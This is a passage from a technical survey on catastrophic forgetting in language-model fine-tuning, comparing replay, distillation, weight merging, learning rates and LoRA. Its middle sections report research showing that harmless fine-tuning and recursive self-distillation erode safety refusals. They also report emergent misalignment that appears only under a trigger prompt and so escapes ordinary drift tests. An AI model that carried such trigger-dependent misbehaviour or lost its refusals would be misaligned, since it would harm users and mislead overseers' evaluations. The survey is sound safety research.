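if one ignores interactions between weights. This has the same form as the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. Here, though, Fᵢ is an average over text that the old model writes in response to old prompts, which a developer may no longer have. CPO replaces it with a cruder signal, namely how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. Luo and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared movement equals Fᵢ multiplied by a coefficient. Ranking the weights by movement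 then gives the right order if that coefficient is similar for all of them.

After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved most to a protected list. During later tasks, the loss penalises changes in those weights in proportion to their absolute size. Both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty mattered. Protecting the same number of weights at random left final accuracy at 56.2%, barely above GSPO's. Squaring the changes gave only 57.4%, because a squared penalty stays low when many weights each change slightly. CPO also kept the KL divergence on earlier tasks' own prompts well below GSPO's, as the theory requires. The benefit was smaller for the two-billion-parameter model, which finished at 53.8% with CPO and 49.9% with GSPO.

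CPO's protected list is empty during the first task, and afterwards it contains only weights that changed during this sequence of training. Nothing marks the weights that much earlier safety training relied on. The 11 other benchmarks don't test whether the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a developer who fine-tunes the model on arithmetic has no reason to include such requests in the training data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless and the user intends no harm, and it made the problem widely known.

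The amount of damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues, who developed the 2024 rewriting method, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on seven ordinary datasets. Before this training, 99.8% of the model's replies to harmful requests were safe, judged by a search for key phrases.

| Training data | SFT on original answers | SFT on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 98.3 | 99.2 |
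| Code | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 81.7 | 96.4 |
| General instructions (LIMA) | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| General instructions (OpenHermes) | 91.5 | 96.0 |

Rewriting the answers in the model's own words reduced the loss of safety on every dataset but never eliminated it. It helped most with general instructions, perhaps because those datasets have the strongest style. How much a dataset harms safety is hard to predict from its subject. Training on arithmetic did far more harm than training on code, though neither has anything to do with dangerous requests. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks hardly changed in these experiments, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the loss of safety.

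SFT on long reasoning creates a further risk. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that models trained this way more often reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests. Harmful prompts succeeded more often on checkpoints that did this more. Models trained on answers without the reasoning did not show this correlation. The models trained on reasoning had apparently carried a habit from harmless problems over to harmful requests.

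RL has a better record on safety, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Chen and colleagues tested two sets of safety prompts, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but reported the results only as part of an average drop over five benchmarks. A ten-point fall on one of them would add only two points to that average, and gains in mathematics could offset it. *CFA* gives clearer evidence because it measured refusals separately and found no change in its Qwen 3B model.

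Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theory of why RL with checkable rewards should preserve safety. They treat each answer as following one of several lines of reasoning, each with its own rate of success g and rate of safe answers s. RL with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each line by w = exp(g/β) and rescales. On a given prompt, the rate of safe answers therefore changes by

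Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with both quantities calculated under the base model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays exactly where it was.

If success on the new task is not independent of the other behaviour, β matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, and that safe answers succeed 20% of the time and unsafe ones 80%. The share of safe answers falls from 90% to 83% at β = 1, and to 2% at β = 0.1. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound, but at β = 0.1 it allows a change of 2.9 in a quantity that can't change by more than 1.

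The theory treats each prompt separately, so it does not address the main difficulty, which is that training on one task can change behaviour on another. No answer to a harmful request outside the training set earns a reward, so w is constant and the formula predicts no change. But training on mathematics changes the weights that a real network also uses to answer that request.

Cho and colleagues report that RL on mathematics or programming maintained or improved safety across five sets of harmful prompts. They tested models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and two RL algorithms. However, three of the six RL models started from versions of Qwen without instruction tuning, which probably had less safety behaviour to lose.

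RL can weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining, one aimed at safety and the other at ordinary web text. After the same SFT, they refused 88.2% and 89.5% of harmful prompts. The researchers then trained both with GRPO on Countdown, the task on which Chen and colleagues had seen no average loss. Both branches lost refusals, and the web branch lost far more. Their refusal rates had been similar before GRPO, so a developer can't predict how well the behaviour will survive from a test before training, even one that uses the right prompts.

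### Self-distillation on a model's own refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that self-distillation can destroy refusals even when the model starts out safe and learns only from its own answers. They used 14-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families and 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the current model with a harmless cue in its prompt, such as a word of praise or a remark about liking owls. After every step, they gave the teacher the student's new weights.

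They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe questions of SORRY-Bench. With the word of praise as the cue, training with forward KL on text the teacher wrote raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Training with reverse KL on text the student wrote raised it to between 47% and 57%. With the remark about owls as the cue, Qwen3's compliance reached 73% even when it trained on its own text. Performance in mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact. These figures come from the training epoch that scored worst for safety on validation questions, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical run.

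Training on the student's own text with reverse KL thus reduced the damage without preventing it. Praise from a simulated user also raised compliance, from 31% to as much as 55% after training on the student's text and 64% after training on the teacher's, even though the user was instructed to accept refusals and explicitly praised them. With a control cue, an instruction not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell.

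Compounding from a moving teacher may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. Adding the harmless cues to the base model's prompt left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the first teacher was no less safe than the student, and the harmful direction must have emerged during training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried harmless training prompts. Randomly generated ones caused no misalignment, which fits the idea that damage requires overlap between the training prompts and the affected behaviour. But they then searched for harmless prompts that would cause misalignment, and found some. Training on these with the student's own text raised compliance from 31% to 53% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 70% for Phi-4. On a second safety benchmark, the rise for Qwen3 was not statistically significant. Prompts can evidently overlap inside the network even when their subjects are unrelated.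 *Denser ≠ Better*, which found the largest losses at intermediate distances between tasks, measured distance by the text of the questions, so it would not detect this kind of overlap.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow data

Sometimes the new data contain only one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as poor medical advice. A model trained on them may start to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It has then forgotten the base model's good behaviour on those questions.

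One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. During training, a system prompt asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will link the behaviour to that instruction and behave well without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether on-policy training makes this safer. GPT-4.1 trained on-policy showed no misalignment under harmless system prompts. Under the exact training prompt, about 12% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's text. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

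Measuring drift on ordinary prompts would miss this kind of damage, because the model behaves well until the trigger appears. Any test of old behaviour covers a sample of prompts, and the bound in *RL Forgets!* applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

A penalty on drift could also prevent broad misbehaviour by preventing the model from learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) therefore tested its candidate penalties in three ways. It trained models on narrow bad data about code, law, medicine or security, then measured misbehaviour on general questions and on the narrow subject itself. It also trained models on harmless data to see whether the penalty stopped them from learning that too. Studies that report only how safe a model remains leave out this last test, but the KL penalty's effect on the smaller model in *RL Forgets!* shows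 why it is needed.

### Low drift also preserves faults

Keeping a model close to the base model preserves the base model's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour. Sanati and colleagues likewise define forgetting to include the loss of incorrect information. Before any self-distillation, Qwen3 14B complied with 31% of the unsafe questions in SORRY-Bench. A method that caused no drift on those questions would leave the rate at 31% and would count as preventing forgetting perfectly.

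The bound on lost reward also limits how much reward can be gained. If K is 0.02 nats on a set of harmful prompts, the rate of safe answers can't rise or fall by more than ten percentage points. Cho and colleagues' result also rules out improvement, since under independence RL leaves an unsafe model exactly as unsafe as before.

Correcting a fault requires drift on the prompts where the fault appears, ideally without much change elsewhere. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tried to do this by using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, with safety guidance in its prompt. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on answers the student had generated. This gave a better balance between safety and reasoning than training on fixed text from the same model or learning from an external teacher. The advantage was largest for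 small models, at 8.85 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 with 0.6 billion. Most of the change was in the early tokens, where the model starts either to comply or to refuse.

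## Replay, weight merging and restoring lost behaviour

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually still has the old weights, and may have some of the old training data. Both preserve behaviour that fine-tuning can erase, so they can help prevent or repair forgetting, whichever of the four views of its cause is right. Gentler training may achieve much of the same effect without either.

### Replay in supervised fine-tuning

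Replay means mixing examples of old behaviour into training on the new task. In the two-mode model, SFT on new examples alone pushes the old share m to zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that with replay the best share equals the fraction of old examples, λ. The training data then follow the distribution

λ·O(y) + (1 − λ)·N(y),

and a learner whose two components are already right can match it only by setting m = λ, where forward KL is zero.

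Let m be the model's share of old behaviour and λ the share of old examples in the training data. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of m is m − λ, so training moves m towards λ. A model that starts with 75% old behaviour and trains on 5% old examples therefore moves towards 5% old behaviour.

This is too pessimistic for many uses of a language model, because old examples come with their own prompts. If 5% of the examples are requests for code, the loss on those requests is lowest when the model answers them as it did before, however rare they are. The fraction then determines how strongly training restores the code answers when other examples change them through shared weights. The exact result applies when the model can't tell from the prompt which behaviour the user wants.

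By the same lemma, a developer can't prevent forgetting in the new model by sending 5% of requests to the old model and training the new one so that their combined output fits the new data. The new model's own share of old behaviour still falls to zero, and the combined system keeps only the 5% that the old model supplies.

Replay also protects only the abilities that its data covers. Lai and colleagues trained a model with SFT on several tasks in turn, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5% to 30.6%. Training on all the tasks at once, the fullest form of replay, still lowered the score by 14.3 points, because the tasks did not cover the general knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests.

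### Replay under reverse KL

When reverse KL has a target that already includes the old behaviour, replay leaves the best share where it was. It helps with sampling instead. The training text comes from the model, and a model that seldom shows the old behaviour may produce none of it in a whole batch. If the old share is 1%, the chance that 64 answers include no old behaviour is

0.99⁶⁴ = 0.53.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan therefore draw a fraction λ of each batch from old examples. The chance of a batch of N answers with no old behaviour becomes

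[(1 − λ)(1 − m)]ᴺ ≤ (1 − λ)ᴺ.

With 5% replay and 64 answers, the bound is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Including the model's own 1% lowers the chance to about 2%.

Treating the old examples as the model's own would distort the average gradient, so each answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixture. In this example, if old and new answers don't overlap, an old answer has a weight of 0.17 and a new one 1.05. Old answers are about six times as common as before but count about a sixth as much, so the average gradient is unchanged. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − λ), so a few unusual answers can't dominate a batch.

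It is less clear how much harm a batch without old answers does. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan liken it to a step of training on new behaviour alone. But if the components don't overlap and the new one already matches its target, every answer in such a batch has the same log ratio to the target. An algorithm that subtracts the batch average then leaves the old component's share unchanged. The bigger risk is probably that a step damages old answers through shared weights, an effect the lemma leaves out, and the batch has no old answers to correct the damage.

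### Replaying a model's own answers

Anyone who fine-tunes another company's model will probably lack its original training data, but the model can generate a substitute before it is fine-tuned. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. Before training, the company had the model answer a broad set of chat prompts, then mixed those answers with the documents. Mixtures with at least 30% chat preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved that ability less well than the model's own answers.

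Even when the company used SFT to train Qwen3-32B only on the model's own answers, its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. By the replay lemma, the starting model is already the best model for that dataset, so the damage must come from how training proceeds. The company suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, and that training on it shifts the model. The fixed answers would then no longer come from the current model, and errors would build up.

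### Restoring behaviour from an earlier checkpoint

Thinking Machines then repaired the fine-tuned 8B model. This model generated answers to the chat prompts, the original Qwen3-8B computed probabilities for each token of those answers, and training reduced the reverse KL between the two models. This stage used none of the company documents. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
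|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation restored four of the six lost points and also increased knowledge of the documents. Unlike replay by SFT, it uses a teacher that can correct whatever the student currently writes. It needs prompts that call for the old behaviour, but no old answers. A developer worried about refusals could add harmful requests to the prompts and use the old model as the teacher, though these tests covered only instruction following and document knowledge. Replay had also prevented most of the damage before the repair began, so the model that had fallen to 45% would have been a harder test.

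Shenfeld and colleagues used this procedure, which they called re-invocation, as a baseline for SDFT. It recovered 56% of the average loss after chemistry training, 81% after tool calls and 45% after medicine, and changed accuracy on the new tasks by at most 0.2 points. After chemistry training, it raised the programming score from 54.8 to 63.4, close to the original 65.8, but raised the instruction-following score only from 35.3 to 52.9, against an original 74.3. More distillation might have closed that gap, or the training may have removed some of the ability rather than just suppressing it.

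Large developers face the same problem when one round of RL damages the results of another. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the models whose developers had to solve it.

### Self-distillation against simpler repairs

Restoring a skill through distillation is weak evidence for the method if ordinary retraining works as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on science questions and then on tool calls, and tried four ways of recovering its accuracy on the science questions. In the method they call SDFT, the teacher was the checkpoint from before the tool-call training. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds.

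| Model | Science | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| After science training | 60.8 | 53.3 |
| After tool-call training | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| Repaired with SDFT | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Repaired with SFT | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Repaired with forward-KL distillation | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| Repaired with replay | 66.2 | 66.3 |

SFT recovered as much science performance as SDFT, and replay recovered more but lost about one point on tool calls. SFT and SDFT also restored general abilities to similar levels. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems had fallen from 88.6% to 84.2%, and rose to 87.6% with SFT and 87.0% with SDFT. Three of the four repairs left the model better at science than it was before the forgetting, so they must have taught it something new. The paper's formula for SDFT gives forward KL, but its settings specify reverse KL on the student's own text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of KL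 direction.

Distillation looks better as a way to avoid further damage. Liu and colleagues trained one model on tool calls, science, programming and mathematics in turn, then tried to repair tool calls, which had lost only one point. Repair with SFT lowered tool-call accuracy from 70.1% to 56.7%. It also lowered programming from 58.7% to zero, because the model no longer wrote code in the required format. Both kinds of distillation kept tool calls at 70% or above and programming within about two points of its earlier score.

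With the tasks in another order, the model's programming accuracy fell from 67.3% to 9.3% after training on tool calls, then rose to 61.3% after training on mathematics, with no programming examples in between. The skill had evidently survived, and the drop was due to format.

The study also covers damage from compression, which calls for a similar repair although it isn't forgetting in the sense used here. Storing each of Gemma-4-12B's weights in four bits lowered its tool-call accuracy from 51.6% to 40.2%. SDFT, with the uncompressed model as teacher, raised it to 52.6%, and SFT raised it to 67.0%. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, lowered the model's MMLU score from 77.6 to 55.2. Repairing tool calls with SDFT raised that score to 62.7, whereas SFT lowered it to 54.0, though SFT again did better on tool calls.

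Liu and colleagues tested whether recovery works by restoring the old arrangement of the model's internal representations. They penalised the model for resembling the teacher's representations, which lowered the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from about 0.98 to 0.19. The model still regained 5.7 points on science, compared with 6.5 without the penalty. A stronger penalty lowered similarity only slightly further, to 0.14, but cut the gain to 2.9 points. They interpret this as evidence that realignment matters. However, the run with the weaker penalty suggests that most of the recovery doesn't depend on realignment, and the stronger penalty may have disturbed training.

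### Merging old and new weights

Merging requires no further training. If W₀ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W₁ the same matrix afterwards, the merged matrix is

W = W₀ + s(W₁ − W₀),

with s between 0 and 1. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights, so s = 0.5 leaves about a quarter of the drift. A score that improves in proportion to the change would keep half of its gain. Merging helps when gains shrink more slowly than losses in this way, which isn't guaranteed for changes as large as those in real fine-tuning.

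Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried merging in *Denser ≠ Better*, on the model that SDPO had trained on mathematics. One version moved the weights halfway back to their old values. A more selective version used a singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into directions ordered by size, then kept the 16 largest at half strength and discarded the rest. They hypothesised that the new skill would lie mainly in the large directions and some of the interference in the small ones.

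With this selective merge, the average loss on the eight benchmarks outside mathematics shrank from 0.93 points to 0.13. The AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, keeping about three quarters of the gain over the base model's 32.7%. The averages understate the effect of merging because SDPO's gains in tool calls and programming had partly offset its larger losses in science and logic. Losses on benchmarks that scored below the base model totalled 15.1 points before merging and 4.7 after. Merging also removed most of the gains in tool calls and programming.

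GRPO still performed better outside mathematics and worse on AIME. The merge started from a model trained on a single task, which is a much easier case than the four-task sequence in which SDPO lost most of what it had learned.

A developer can also keep the old model and use the fine-tuned one to inform its answers. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, and the old model reads that answer before writing its own. The old weights never change, so the remaining danger is that a bad answer misleads the old model. In two examples with a fine-tuned model specialised in food, about 30% of the old model's attention to the prompt went to the fine-tuned model's answer when it was useful, and about 16% when it was an invented answer to an unrelated question.

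### Lower learning rates

Many comparisons in this field may have made SFT look worse than it needs to be. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), subtitled "SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think", recommends tuning for what a model keeps as well as what it gains. Shenfeld and colleagues chose settings for SDFT and its baselines by accuracy on the new task alone, which favours fast learning even when it damages the model's other abilities.

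*RL's Razor* compared methods more carefully, at equal accuracy. But in the language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues tried no SFT learning rate below 10⁻⁵ and made at most two passes through the data, so the results can't show what a lower rate with more passes would do. In the robot experiments, they tried rates as low as 10⁻⁶.

There is some reason to expect a lower learning rate to do less lasting damage. Luo and colleagues found that old behaviour disappears in a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while internal representations decay in a time proportional to 1/η². If the time needed to learn the new task is also proportional to 1/η, a run at a tenth of the learning rate needs ten times as many steps. It would suppress old behaviour just as much, but do only 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth, of the damage to internal representations.

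A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. In one test in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Qwen3-14B-Base learned less and forgot more at the lower rate after one pass through the data.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7 | 64.2 |
| 5×10⁻⁵, one pass | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| 10⁻⁵, one pass | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| 10⁻⁵, two passes | 39.0 | 41.6 |

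The slower run may have stopped during an early collapse that the faster run had already begun to recover from, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. Even two passes at the lower learning rate add up to less than half of the faster run's total movement, measured as learning rate times steps.

Tuning the learning rate narrows the gap between SFT and competing methods, but whether it closes the gap seems to depend on the task. In Thinking Machines' test of SDFT, SFT at a moderate learning rate preserved an earlier skill. Chen and colleagues, however, found that lowering the rate reduced SFT's accuracy on the new task.

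### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, 59.5% against 64.5%, because it had learned less to begin with.

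LoRA can cause about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning when the model learns the same amount with each. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the answers to 168 new MMLU questions with either method. It forgot the answers to 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286) than with full fine-tuning (264).

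Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces that result on GPT-2 under the same rule. It also finds that when full fine-tuning may use lower rates, it always has a checkpoint that beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting, provided that training uses the same optimiser as pretraining. LoRA therefore seems to have acted partly as a substitute for a lower learning rate.

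Among adapters, LoRA is still a reasonable default. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods in 12 settings, and LoRA forgot least in nine of them. In one of the other three it forgot most, after the selection procedure picked an unusually high learning rate for it. When Thinking Machines used LoRA, their model learned less about the company documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

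### What each method needs

| Method | Old data | Old weights | Extra sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in SFT | Prompts and answers | No | No |
| Replay of the old model's answers | Prompts only | Yes, to write the answers | Once, before training |
| Distillation from an earlier checkpoint | Prompts only | Yes, as the teacher | Throughout the repair |
| Weight merging | None | Yes | No |
| Old model reads the new one's answer | None | Yes, for as long as the system is in use | An extra answer to every request |
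| Lower learning rate | None | No | No, but often more training steps |
| LoRA | None | Yes, frozen under the adapter | No |

Methods that train on no old data still need some for testing, because choosing the merging strength or the learning rate requires checking what the model has lost. Methods can also be combined, as Thinking Machines did with replay and distillation.

The choice of method often depends on access to the weights. Someone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can try several merging strengths in an afternoon, and can go back to the old model if none works. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's interface has no weights to merge and usually can't run a custom distillation loss. They can still replay answers collected from the model before training, and adjust the learning rate as far as the interface allows.
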